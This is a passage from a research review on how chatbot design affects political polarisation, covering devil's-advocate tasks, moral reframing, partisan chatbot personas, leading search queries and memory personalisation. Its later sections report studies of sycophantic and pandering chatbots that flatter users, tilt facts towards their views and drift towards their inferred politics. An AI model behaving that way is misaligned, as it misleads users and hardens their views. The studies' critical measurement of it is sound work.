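Taken together, the conversations with AI did not reduce affective polarisation more than writing an essay did. That comparison is weak because only 58 people wrote essays. By the rule for sample sizes given earlier, a comparison of groups of 469 and 58 can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 or more. Among people arguing their own side, the chatbot seemed to reduce polarisation more than an essay did (d = 0.33), but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Even a clear advantage would not show that AI was responsible, because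 the essay writers had nobody to talk to, and a conversation with another person might have worked as well.

However, people who argued their own side with the chatbot ended up less supportive of democratic norms than those who argued their own side in an essay (d = 0.35). Since 44% of participants started with the highest possible score for this support, the measure could detect falls more easily than rises. Still, the result is another case in which warmer feelings towards opponents did not go with stronger democratic attitudes.

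### A delayed gain in empathy?

People who had argued against their own view seemed to benefit later. They scored 0.58 points higher on a questionnaire about seeing other people's perspectives at the start of the second session than at the end of the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget why they dismissed it. Here, people might have forgotten the chatbot's rebuttals but remembered their own arguments for the other side.

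The evidence for this idea is thin. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and did not adjust for the number of tests they ran. The comparison with essay writers rests on ten people, and about a third of all participants did not return. Empathy also did not increase significantly over the study as a whole. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak for designers to rely on yet.

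We also don't know how long the immediate benefits of arguing one's own side lasted. Affective polarisation had risen again by the start of the second session. But participants were then rating people who disagreed with them about a different issue, so their feelings about opponents on the first issue might still have been warmer.

### Why the classroom results did not carry over

Teachers have used debates in which students play devil's advocate, arguing for a position they reject. Earlier studies found that this made students' opinions less polarised. Psychologists also had reason to expect this effect, because people often find arguments they produce themselves more convincing than arguments they are given.

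Zhu and colleagues attribute the different result to the chatbot arguing too well. A user struggling to argue against postal voting faced a fluent, apparently knowledgeable opponent defending what the user already believed, which the researchers think discouraged people from reconsidering. Their results for empathy fit this explanation. Straight after the task, people who had argued against their own view with the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side than people who had done so in an essay (d = 0.53). Among those arguing their own side, the chatbot increased understanding compared with an essay (d = 0.74).

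However, a student playing devil's advocate also faces someone who defends the student's real opinion, so hearing one's own side defended can't be the whole explanation. The opponent's skill may matter, since a classmate is less likely than GPT-5.1 to have a reply to every argument. The difficulty of the task may matter too. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that self-produced arguments lose their advantage when they are hard to think of, and students who have time to prepare may find the task easier than someone who must answer a chatbot at once.

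Many participants may also have made little effort. They were paid online workers, and 17.3% of those asked to argue against their own view did not do so, even though the researchers had already rejected 27% of the completed first sessions for poor quality. The researchers were right to keep these participants in the analysis, because removing them would have left a group unusually comfortable with the task. But keeping them probably made playing devil's advocate look less effective than it is for people who really try.

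These explanations suggest that the AI could help users who play devil's advocate build the other side's case, instead of opposing them. For example, it could ask what a gun owner might fear about a register of sales, then suggest a stronger version of the user's answer. The user would still do some of the thinking, without hearing an expert defence of their existing view. Zhu and colleagues did not test this design. In the Ideological Turing Test experiment, hostility stayed lower for weeks only among people who had debated from the other side, which is another reason not to give up on the exercise.

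### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the listener already holds. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) start from a theory that sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In American surveys, liberals give more weight to care and fairness than conservatives do, and less to the other three. People on both sides usually argue from their own values, which may fail to persuade their opponents.

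Suppose someone wants to persuade a conservative to support tighter limits on pollution:

1. The usual argument is that pollution harms people and wildlife. It appeals mainly to care.
2. The speaker looks for a relevant value that conservatives tend to hold more strongly, such as sanctity, which includes purity.
3. The speaker then argues that pollution contaminates the air, the water and people's own bodies, and that tighter limits would keep them pure.

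The same policy can be defended by appealing to different moral values. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) reports that an appeal to purity largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to the environment. In later research, the technique also worked on liberals, who supported military spending more when the argument was that the armed forces help to overcome poverty and racial discrimination.

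A language model seems well suited to this task because it can reframe arguments this way whenever its designer asks. According to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), earlier studies found that people rarely do so without prompting, even when offered a cash prize.

The evidence that reframing works has weakened. In a 2016 paper, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, patriotic appeals persuaded conservatives to care more about the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate that result in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intended behaviour.

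Feinberg and Willer had already acknowledged some inconsistent results in their review, and they suggest that a reframed message may fail if it doesn't connect the policy to the value strongly enough. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a poorly written message could explain almost any failure.

A much larger set of experiments tested reframing in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They told the models to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies. Models given only the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing was significantly less persuasive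 than the basic instruction, and so was deep canvassing, in which people exchange personal stories without judging each other.

This suggests that designers should not make reframing a chatbot's main strategy. It does not show that reframing has no effect, because a model told to be persuasive may already appeal to the listener's values when that seems useful. If a chatbot uses reframing, asking people what they value is probably better than guessing from their politics. In one field experiment that Feinberg and Willer describe, door-to-door canvassers made persuasive arguments for abortion rights by using a value the resident had mentioned earlier.

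Most of this research measures support for a policy, so it doesn't show whether reframing reduces hostility. Reframing might even increase hostility. The title of Kodapanakkal and colleagues' *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* indicates that moral arguments can persuade people and also make them see an issue in more moral terms. Someone who comes to see pollution as defilement may support tighter limits but think worse of anyone who opposes them.

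### Which choices have experimental support

To reduce affective polarisation, the best-supported choice is to avoid an unreceptive tone. A chatbot can acknowledge the user's concern, find a real point of agreement and hedge only what is uncertain, and the experiments suggest that this will not make it less persuasive. Minson and colleagues found that agreement explained more of the improvement in readers' opinions of the writer than any other feature, and they suspect that it corrects people's exaggerated ideas of how much they disagree. Empty praise would not correct those ideas, so the agreement should be specific.

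On the available evidence, facts change opinions more than rhetorical technique does. However, the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate. A designer who tells a chatbot to use more evidence therefore needs to check that evidence, and should not judge the design by how much it changes opinions.

Conversation also seems to change opinions more than text does. In the same experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. But the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to include many more facts than a 200-word message can, so a longer article might close much of the gap.

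Moderate evidence supports letting users defend their own view while the chatbot makes the opposing case, though it comes from one experiment and the differences are small. If an exercise asks users to argue the other side, a cooperative discussion is better than a debate. None of these chatbots presented itself as a member of a party, and Kim and colleagues' findings on partisan chatbots suggest that a party label would change the results.

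Other ideas are plausible but unproven. Ending each message with a question is easy and may help people feel heard, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of receptive wording. Moral reframing has failed often enough that designers should test it on their own users before relying on it. An AI that helps people build the other side's case might preserve what worked in classrooms, and would be worth comparing with both writing an essay alone and using a chatbot that argues back.

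## Who the opposing view appears to come from

A chatbot can present an objection to background checks in its own neutral voice, as the view of many Republicans, or as the view of a Democrat who disagrees with most of the party. The argument can be the same each time, but the reader learns something different about who believes it. That matters for hostility because people feel it towards other people more than towards arguments.

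### Conversations between real opponents

According to the contact hypothesis, meeting members of a disliked group can reduce prejudice, because people generalise from the person they met to the whole group. Gordon Allport, the psychologist who made the idea famous, thought it would work only if the two sides had equal status, cooperated, shared a goal and had the support of authorities. Two strangers arguing online meet few of these conditions.

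Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tested contact over video calls. In their first experiment, 478 Americans each spent about 12 minutes describing their perfect day to a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only 260 of them which party their partner supported. Those 260 afterwards rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than the rest did (d = 0.34). The conversation therefore improved people's feelings about the other party more when they knew that their partner supported it. Three months later the difference had vanished.

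The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what each person liked about their own party, and others discussed what each disliked about the other party. Talking about a perfect day again increased warmth (d = 0.41), but neither political topic had a significant effect. People who had praised their own parties to each other also felt less listened to.

Criticism went a little better than praise, in that those pairs talked for longer and afterwards thought conversation between the parties was more important. Santoro and Broockman listened to some of the recordings and heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party. The estimated effect on warmth was small (d = 0.15), and with 338 people split between four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

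Other people have become less polarised after discussing politics with an opponent. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) invited Democrats and Republicans to test what looked like a new social media app. Over a week, each user exchanged messages about immigration or gun control with someone from the other party, under a pseudonym. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same topic. In a survey several days later, presented as being about health, people who had exchanged at least ten messages were 0.22 standard deviations less polarised than the comparison group.

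That figure combines changes in people's opinions and feelings, and only the change in opinions was significant on its own. The result therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with Santoro and Broockman's video-call study, which mainly measured feelings of warmth.

Combs and colleagues also varied what the app told people about their partner:

| Label on the partner | Overall reduction | Reduction in feelings only |
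|---|---|---|
| Other party (true) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Own party (false) | 0.26 | 0.15, not significant |
| None | 0.15, not significant | 0.05, not significant |

The unlabelled conversations barely changed people's feelings, which fits the video experiment. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, so this is only weak evidence that people need to know the other person's party for their feelings to change. People given the false label, who thought they were hearing disagreement from their own side, also seem to have become less polarised.

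The benefit may sometimes last longer than it did in the video calls. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which a conversation with the other side reduced affective polarisation for three months. But Rossiter and Carlson point out that most of this research took place in settings that favour success. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first experiment, and about one in ten had a conversation.

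### Separating party from opinion

When a Democrat talks with a Republican about guns, the Republican's party and opinion usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one affects the Democrat. Kim and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning a party and a stance to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot responded to each participant's view on behalf of "many" Democrats or Republicans, and either agreed or disagreed with it.

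The table compares three of the bots to an agreeing ally, a bot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. All figures are points on 100-point scales.

| Chatbot | Thermometer gap | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party | Perceived gap on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −9.64 |
| Disagreeing ally | −3.12 | −2.28 | +0.86, not significant | −4.62 |
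| Disagreeing opponent | −3.02 | −0.74, not significant | +2.28 | No significant change |

Hearing from an opponent who agreed with them did most to narrow the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties, mostly because they warmed to the other party. Hearing from an ally who disagreed narrowed the gap mainly by making people cooler towards their own party. It also made them see their own party as 5.4 points further from them on the issue. A designer who wants neighbours to get on would much prefer that people warm to the other party.

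Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by expectation violation. People expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree, so they learn little about either party from a conversation that goes as expected. When a speaker defies that expectation, people may treat the speaker as an individual and then revise their view of the party.

A simpler explanation fits most of the same numbers. People may like a party more when its representative agrees with them and less when the representative disagrees, whether or not that surprises them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how surprising the agreement is.

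The closest this experiment comes to testing the role of surprise is a comparison of topics. Agreement across party lines is probably less surprising on the economy than on abortion or guns, so if surprise explained the effect, an agreeing opponent should have reduced the thermometer gap less in conversations about the economy. Instead, the gap fell by 6.0 points in those conversations and by 4.8 in the others. The results for a disagreeing ally did fit the prediction, with reductions of 2.4 points on the economy and 3.5 on other topics. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the question remains open.

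The disagreeing ally also seems to work mainly on Democrats. It reduced their thermometer gap by 5.1 points, while the 1.0-point reduction among Republicans was not significant. The agreeing opponent reduced the gap by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans.

### Did the disagreeing opponent help at all?

By the main figures, an opponent who disagreed did about as well as an ally who disagreed. There are two reasons to doubt this.

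Many participants did not notice the disagreement. Only 63% of those who talked with the disagreeing opponent said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed with them. When Kim and colleagues limited the analysis to people who correctly identified their bot's stance, the disagreeing opponent's effect fell to 1.81 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.068), while the agreeing opponent's effect rose to 6.15 points. However, people who notice polite disagreement may differ from people who don't, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups in this analysis are comparable.

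The other problem is that the disagreeing bots' instructions conflicted with their intended role as predictable opponents. Kim and colleagues told the bots that people underestimate how much they agree with the other party, gave examples such as Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate, and asked the bots to correct that misperception. Correcting it meant showing that opponents are less predictable than people think.

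The disagreeing ally had the same instructions, and only 54% of its users recognised the disagreement. But its effect was almost the same among those who did (3.09 points), and another experiment gives the finding some support. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), about 3,300 people in the United States and Britain replied to a counterargument on an issue they cared about. GPT-4 wrote the counterarguments, which appeared to come from a social media user of the participant's own party, the other party or no stated party.

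Affective polarisation was lower after a counterargument from an ally than after one from an opponent or from someone with no stated party. Everyone read a counterargument, so it is unclear whether the ally reduced polarisation or the others increased it. Leaving out the writer's party raised the share of respectful, well-reasoned replies by four or five percentage points, and labelling the writer as an opponent drew more partisan attacks. People's positions on the issue did not change, whatever the label.

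### What the unexpected partisans cost

People liked the agreeing ally best. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with the agreeing opponent, 0.71 lower with the disagreeing opponent and 0.80 lower with the disagreeing ally. Encouragingly, the agreeing opponent, which reduced hostility most, was also the second most liked.

Trust in AI is more of a worry. People who had talked to the disagreeing opponent trusted AI less than those who had talked to the agreeing ally, and the gap was nearly twice as large for those who had talked to either unexpected partisan. These people also rated their bot below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party.

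They may have been right. The bot claimed to speak for many Republicans whatever the participant had written, even if few Republicans would have agreed. Because each participant wrote their own statement, there was no survey of real Republicans to compare the bot's claim with. We can't tell whether the 9.64-point fall in the perceived gap made people's perceptions more or less accurate.

Few differences remained after a month. The clearest was that people who had met the disagreeing ally still thought their own party was 3.9 points further from them on the issue. This might be a useful correction, since people tend to imagine their own party as more uniform than it is, but it doesn't mean they felt warmer towards anyone.

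A more basic limitation of an agreeing opponent is that it doesn't present an opposing view. A Democrat who supports background checks and hears a Republican support them too learns nothing about why other people object. The bots did not detectably shift people's positions overall, but in conversations about the economy, positions became 3.6 points more extreme after talking with an agreeing opponent than after talking with an agreeing ally. That finding comes from an unplanned analysis of part of the sample, but hearing that even the other side thinks you are right could plausibly have this effect.

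### A chatbot as a typical opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues tried what they call synthetic contact, which is closer to ordinary contact. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party and let it infer that party's opinions. Their five experiments involved 3,960 American partisans.

The first experiment measured how strongly people wanted to avoid the conversation. The 608 participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration with the other side for three minutes and thinking about their own death for some number of minutes. The software adjusted the length of the second option until the two seemed equally unpleasant, and participants had to go through with their last choice. Three minutes with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent. People evidently minded the AI less, although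 they still seemed to find the conversation unpleasant.

Participants' estimates of the other party's views were also more accurate after the ten-minute conversations described earlier, which raised warmth by 4.3 points. The topic was environmental policy, and Democrats had initially thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly favours them. Accuracy improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and participants whose estimates improved most also tended to warm most. The experiment had no control group, so part of the improvement in accuracy may have come from thinking about the same questions twice.

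The other three experiments compared a political chat with one about cats and dogs. The political chat raised warmth and made people slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent, but most of the added warmth was gone within a week. When the researchers combined two experiments, the remaining effect on warmth seemed to be stronger in the more extreme half of participants (d = 0.26). These are the people a designer most wants to reach, but the planned test for this difference in the longer experiment was not significant.

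These effects seem inconsistent with the weak result for Kim and colleagues' disagreeing opponent, probably because the typical Republican bot often did not disagree much with the user. Nobody had instructed it to do so, and a Democrat expecting hostility could find much common ground with it on green products. It may therefore have been closer to an agreeing opponent.

### Is it easier to disagree with a machine?

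Lira Luttges and colleagues contrast their results with Santoro and Broockman's. Political disagreement warmed people to the party that an AI represented, but not to a human opponent. Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can think about a disagreement more calmly when nobody is there to judge them.

This could be right, but the two sets of experiments differ in the task as well as the partner. Santoro and Broockman asked people to explain what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked them to find out how the other side thinks, and in one experiment to play a policy researcher. Interviewing someone is less confrontational than defending your party to them. A fair test would give people the same task with a human and with an AI.

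The researchers also had a language model score all 4,012 conversations to see how the opponent bots differed from the controls. The largest difference was in how much the bots contradicted stereotypes about the other party, with the opponent bots scoring 2.83 and the controls 1.33 on a five-point scale. A bot discussing cats and dogs has little opportunity to contradict political stereotypes, so this difference is less informative than it looks. The empathy scores are more useful. In the video game experiment, the cats-and-dogs bot scored slightly higher for empathy than the Republican bot, yet its users ended up much colder towards Republicans, so friendliness alone can't explain the result.

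### When an inaccurate bot still helps

Each bot gave more extreme answers than the people it represented, by a little over half a standard deviation. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked the bots the same six questions about green products that people had answered. The Republican bot scored 3.08 on the five-point scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The Democratic bot scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15.

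A bot that expresses exaggerated views can still improve the estimate of someone whose own guess is even less accurate. Suppose a Democrat guesses that Republicans average 2.40, when the true average is 3.73, and after the conversation moves halfway towards the bot's position of 3.08. The new guess is 2.74, which is still too low but closer to the truth. A better-informed Democrat who starts at 3.60 and also moves halfway ends up at 3.34, further from the truth.

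If the bot and the user are wrong in opposite directions, the outcome depends on how far the user moves. A Republican who guesses 4.00 for Democrats, slightly too low, would be more accurate after moving a fifth of the way towards the Democratic bot's position, to 4.12. Adopting the bot's position completely would give 4.58, which is further off than the original guess.

The same bot can inform one user and mislead another, so a designer should find out what users believe, and what the other party's supporters really think, before showing anyone a simulated partisan. Giving the model the survey results, as Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest, would be better still. Those results should include the spread of opinion as well as the average.

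### Why an AI source might lower resistance

A chatbot can also present the other side's case without claiming to belong to that side. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people identical messages against their own views and changed only the supposed author. In one experiment, 449 people read a message about universal health care attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. They thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and much less intent on persuading them. In another experiment, about vaccination, people were more receptive to the opposing view when they thought it came from an AI rather than a social media influencer.

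A third experiment measured hostility in 665 people. After reading a message about gun control, people rated the other side at 40.5 on the thermometer if they thought an AI had written it and 36.0 if they thought an advocacy group had. Lu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Advocacy groups want to persuade their readers, so an AI can easily compare well with one, and seeing the group's name may have made people colder toward the other side. The comparisons with an expert and with an ordinary participant were fairer, but for those the researchers reported only how people judged the source.

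Other findings on AI sources are mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 people checking political facts preferred help from an AI to help from an adviser in the other party (d = 0.47), and even to help from one in their own (d = 0.23). But Zoizner et al. (2025) found that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the other side, and were no more willing to read it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100, and the effect did not differ significantly between readers who thought a person had written them and those who thought an AI had.

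These results are compatible if people like AI as a tool for checking facts but not as a journalist, and if their opinion of the author matters less than the argument once they have read it. No single experiment has tested both ideas together. For now, an AI label looks more useful for getting people to consider an opposing argument than for making the argument more convincing.

Any advantage also depends on people believing that the AI is neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the other party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. The warning made the conversation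 28% less persuasive, and people who had seen it wrote more and argued more.

Most of the persuasive effect remained, so a chatbot with a partisan reputation can still inform people. But a company that wants its chatbot to sound neutral has to keep the trust of both parties, and both its executives' politics and its model's answers can affect that trust.

### Choosing a voice

Suppose the user is a Democrat who supports background checks on all gun sales. The designer could begin the answer in any of these ways:

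| Voice | Opening |
|---|---|
| Neutral | One objection to wider checks is that criminals often get guns without one. |
| Expected partisan | Many Republicans object that criminals often get guns without a check. |
| Disagreeing ally | Some Democrats doubt that wider checks would stop criminals. |
| Agreeing opponent | Some Republican gun owners support wider checks too. |

The neutral opening is probably best if the aim is for the user to consider the objection. It gives them no party to attack, and people seem to reply more thoughtfully when none is named. It may do less to improve their feelings about Republicans, although the listening chatbot in the previous section had no party label and still warmed people towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue.

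Naming the party makes more sense when people have an exaggerated idea of it and the designer has survey data to correct them. If the user already knows what most Republicans think, the label adds little information and gives the user a reason to argue.

Showing users an opponent who agrees with them has the best evidence for reducing hostility straight after a conversation, provided that such people exist in reasonable numbers. A product should not invent them. It could quote a named Republican who supports checks and report what share of the party agrees, which might also reassure users who suspect the example is unrepresentative. The effect may be smaller outside a conversation. The feed ranker that added posts contradicting party stereotypes had no significant effect on polarisation by itself and made people's experience slightly worse.

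Showing people an ally who disagrees with them is harder to recommend, because most of the effect comes from making them like their own party less. It could suit a designer who is mainly worried about favouritism, or about people assuming that everyone on their side agrees.

An answer can also combine these voices. It could give the main objection neutrally, state how many Republicans share it, and then quote one who doesn't. The user would hear the opposing case and learn that the other party is divided over it. No experiment has compared such an answer with one that uses a single voice, but it would be easy to build and every part of it could be true.

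## How users steer, avoid or personalise away opposing views

Designers can choose fair sources, a considerate tone and a suitable voice, but users still decide what to ask. Users can undo the balance by asking leading questions, preferring a chatbot that agrees with them, or using one that remembers their politics. They can also avoid opposing views altogether. Similarly, users of simulated debates picked too many personas who agreed with them.

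### Leading questions

Suppose a search tool draws on ten passages about background checks for gun buyers. Five find that checks reduce gun crime, and five find that they make little difference. The software fetches the four passages closest in meaning to the user's question, and a language model summarises them:

| Question | Passages fetched | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why do background checks fail to stop criminals? | Four that find little difference | Criminals get guns from friends, theft and illegal dealers. |
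| How do background checks affect gun crime? | Two from each side | Some studies find less gun crime, while others find little change. |

Everything in the first answer could be true, but the reader gets no hint that half the collection disagrees.

Sharma and colleagues compared a search engine with chatbots partly to find out whether chatting encourages people to ask such questions. The topics were universal health care, student debt relief and federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay. The first experiment used neutral chatbots, with or without links to their sources. The second added 148 people whose chatbot was slanted towards or against their view, and reused the neutral chatbot's 75 users for comparison, for a total of 223 people, although the paper's introduction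 gives 213.

The researchers measured the lean of each person's queries by taking the percentage that favoured the person's own side and subtracting the percentage that favoured the other side. Someone with three supportive queries and two opposing ones has a lean of 60 − 40 = 20 points. They scored the essays the same way, counting sentences instead of queries. Participants also rated their agreement with two new articles, one from each side, on a five-point scale.

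| System | Lean of queries | Hardening of position (six-point scale) | Lean of essay | Extra agreement with own side's article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5 | 0.03 | 35.4 | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0 | 0.08 | 34.8 | 1.79 |
| Neutral chatbot with links | 16.2 | −0.08 | 34.8 | 1.89 |
| Chatbot slanted towards the user | 42.9 | 0.27 | 51.7 | 2.44 |
| Chatbot slanted against the user | 12.3 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 1.51 |

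People asked the neutral chatbots more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine. Their positions and essays were no more one-sided, perhaps because the chatbots' answers stayed fairly balanced. But they agreed with their own side's article by a wider margin, which could make their later reading more selective. Links to sources didn't help, and people clicked fewer than one link every two sessions.

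The search engine's users were more selective in opening articles than their queries suggest. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. The chatbots' users were selective too, spending 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading opposing ones.

The agreeable chatbot made people's queries far more one-sided and seems to have hardened their positions slightly, although the difference from the neutral chatbot was just short of significance (p = 0.053). The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced but had little effect on queries or positions. Participants noticed the opposing chatbot's slant, but they didn't rate the agreeable one as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

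Part of the explanation may be that people talk to a chatbot as they would to a person and go along with what it offers. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

These participants chose their own queries, so the experiments can't show what a leading query does by itself. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, assigned queries at random. In six studies with 1,658 people, some searched Google for a phrase such as "Nuclear energy is good" and others for its opposite. Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query (d = 0.29 to 1.39). When the researchers showed 251 people identical results and varied only the query they were told had been used, their beliefs about caffeine did not differ, so the wording alone didn't cause the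 effect.

ChatGPT's answers had similar effects. Among 774 people who read answers to opposing queries, beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices differed by about half a standard deviation. The answers explicitly acknowledged the other side, so a sentence of acknowledgement is not enough to balance an answer.

People seldom ask leading questions on purpose. Leung and Urminsky asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and write a search query about it. The queries tended to match what people already believed (a correlation of 0.34), but only 8% said they had wanted to confirm those beliefs.

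### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with either an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third separated validation from facts by having some chatbots agree or disagree without giving evidence.

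Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed them less and saw them as highly biased. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, much as participants in Sharma and colleagues' study failed to notice a slant in their favour.

In the third experiment, one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot can therefore probably acknowledge a user's concerns without making their views more extreme, as long as it includes the facts that count against those views.

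Most people use ordinary chatbots, which nobody has told to flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied how such a chatbot affected 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, giving it away and supporting public policies. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with the ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version or neither, and then made their choice.

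The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The extra-sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than having no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

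The likely explanation is that a flattering answer still contains some considerations the user had missed. This may work less well in politics, where people know many of the arguments and have more reason to reject the rest. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues' ordinary chatbots didn't affect political attitudes either. On current evidence, the larger danger comes from chatbots made to be more sycophantic than usual.

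People preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like about as much agreement as they already get, which would give companies little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic or to build ones that argue.

A chatbot's agreement also affects how users handle personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility. Someone who asks a chatbot about a row with a neighbour who supports the other party could therefore be less willing to apologise afterwards, even if the chatbot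 never mentions politics.

### What a chatbot remembers

A chatbot with memory can use a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same neutral question may get different answers. Users seldom decide what goes into that memory. Zannettou's *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user.

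In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University researchers tested the political effect of ChatGPT's memory just before the November 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension entered the same questions in each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

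Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT answers the same question differently each time, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. Suppose one user's answers score −1.0 and −1.5 with memory on, and 0 and −0.5 with it off. The answers differ by an average of 1.0 point between the two settings and by 0.5 within each setting, so the effect of memory is the remaining 0.5.

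Across all users, the effect of memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was largest for questions about news. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. By these figures, memory would widen the gap between the answers a typical Democrat and a typical Republican receive to the same question by less than 0.2 points.

The project describes this as more partisan slant, which is a little misleading. A Republican in Ohio who asked whom to vote for got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, so the answer moved towards the user's side but became more neutral. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer became less neutral, going from 0 with memory off to −3 with it on, and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made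 such a recommendation, both with memory on.

The answers' sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to come from emphasis. Users would struggle to notice this because most never see the answer they would have got with memory turned off.

The results are preliminary and cover one chatbot and people willing to install an extension. The audit may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Political scientists chose the questions, and those people ask themselves would often be less neutral.

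Chatbots may adapt more to what users reveal during a conversation than to what they have stored about them. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models pose as users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the users' initial views in 60–90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to different users. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Princeton audit's, and simulated users may give stronger hints than real people do. But the results suggest that turning memory off would leave much of the problem in place.

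### Readers who want a challenge and readers who don't

In *Presenting diverse political opinions*, Munson and Resnick (2010) varied how many items in a collection of political opinion supported or challenged the reader. They found that some people are "diversity-seeking" and others "challenge-averse". The same mixed page can therefore please one reader and drive another away, and an average satisfaction score could hide both reactions.

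This may be why warnings, and labels showing an article's side or its author's expertise, often help only readers already open to other views. A challenge-averse reader can use the same label to skip the article.

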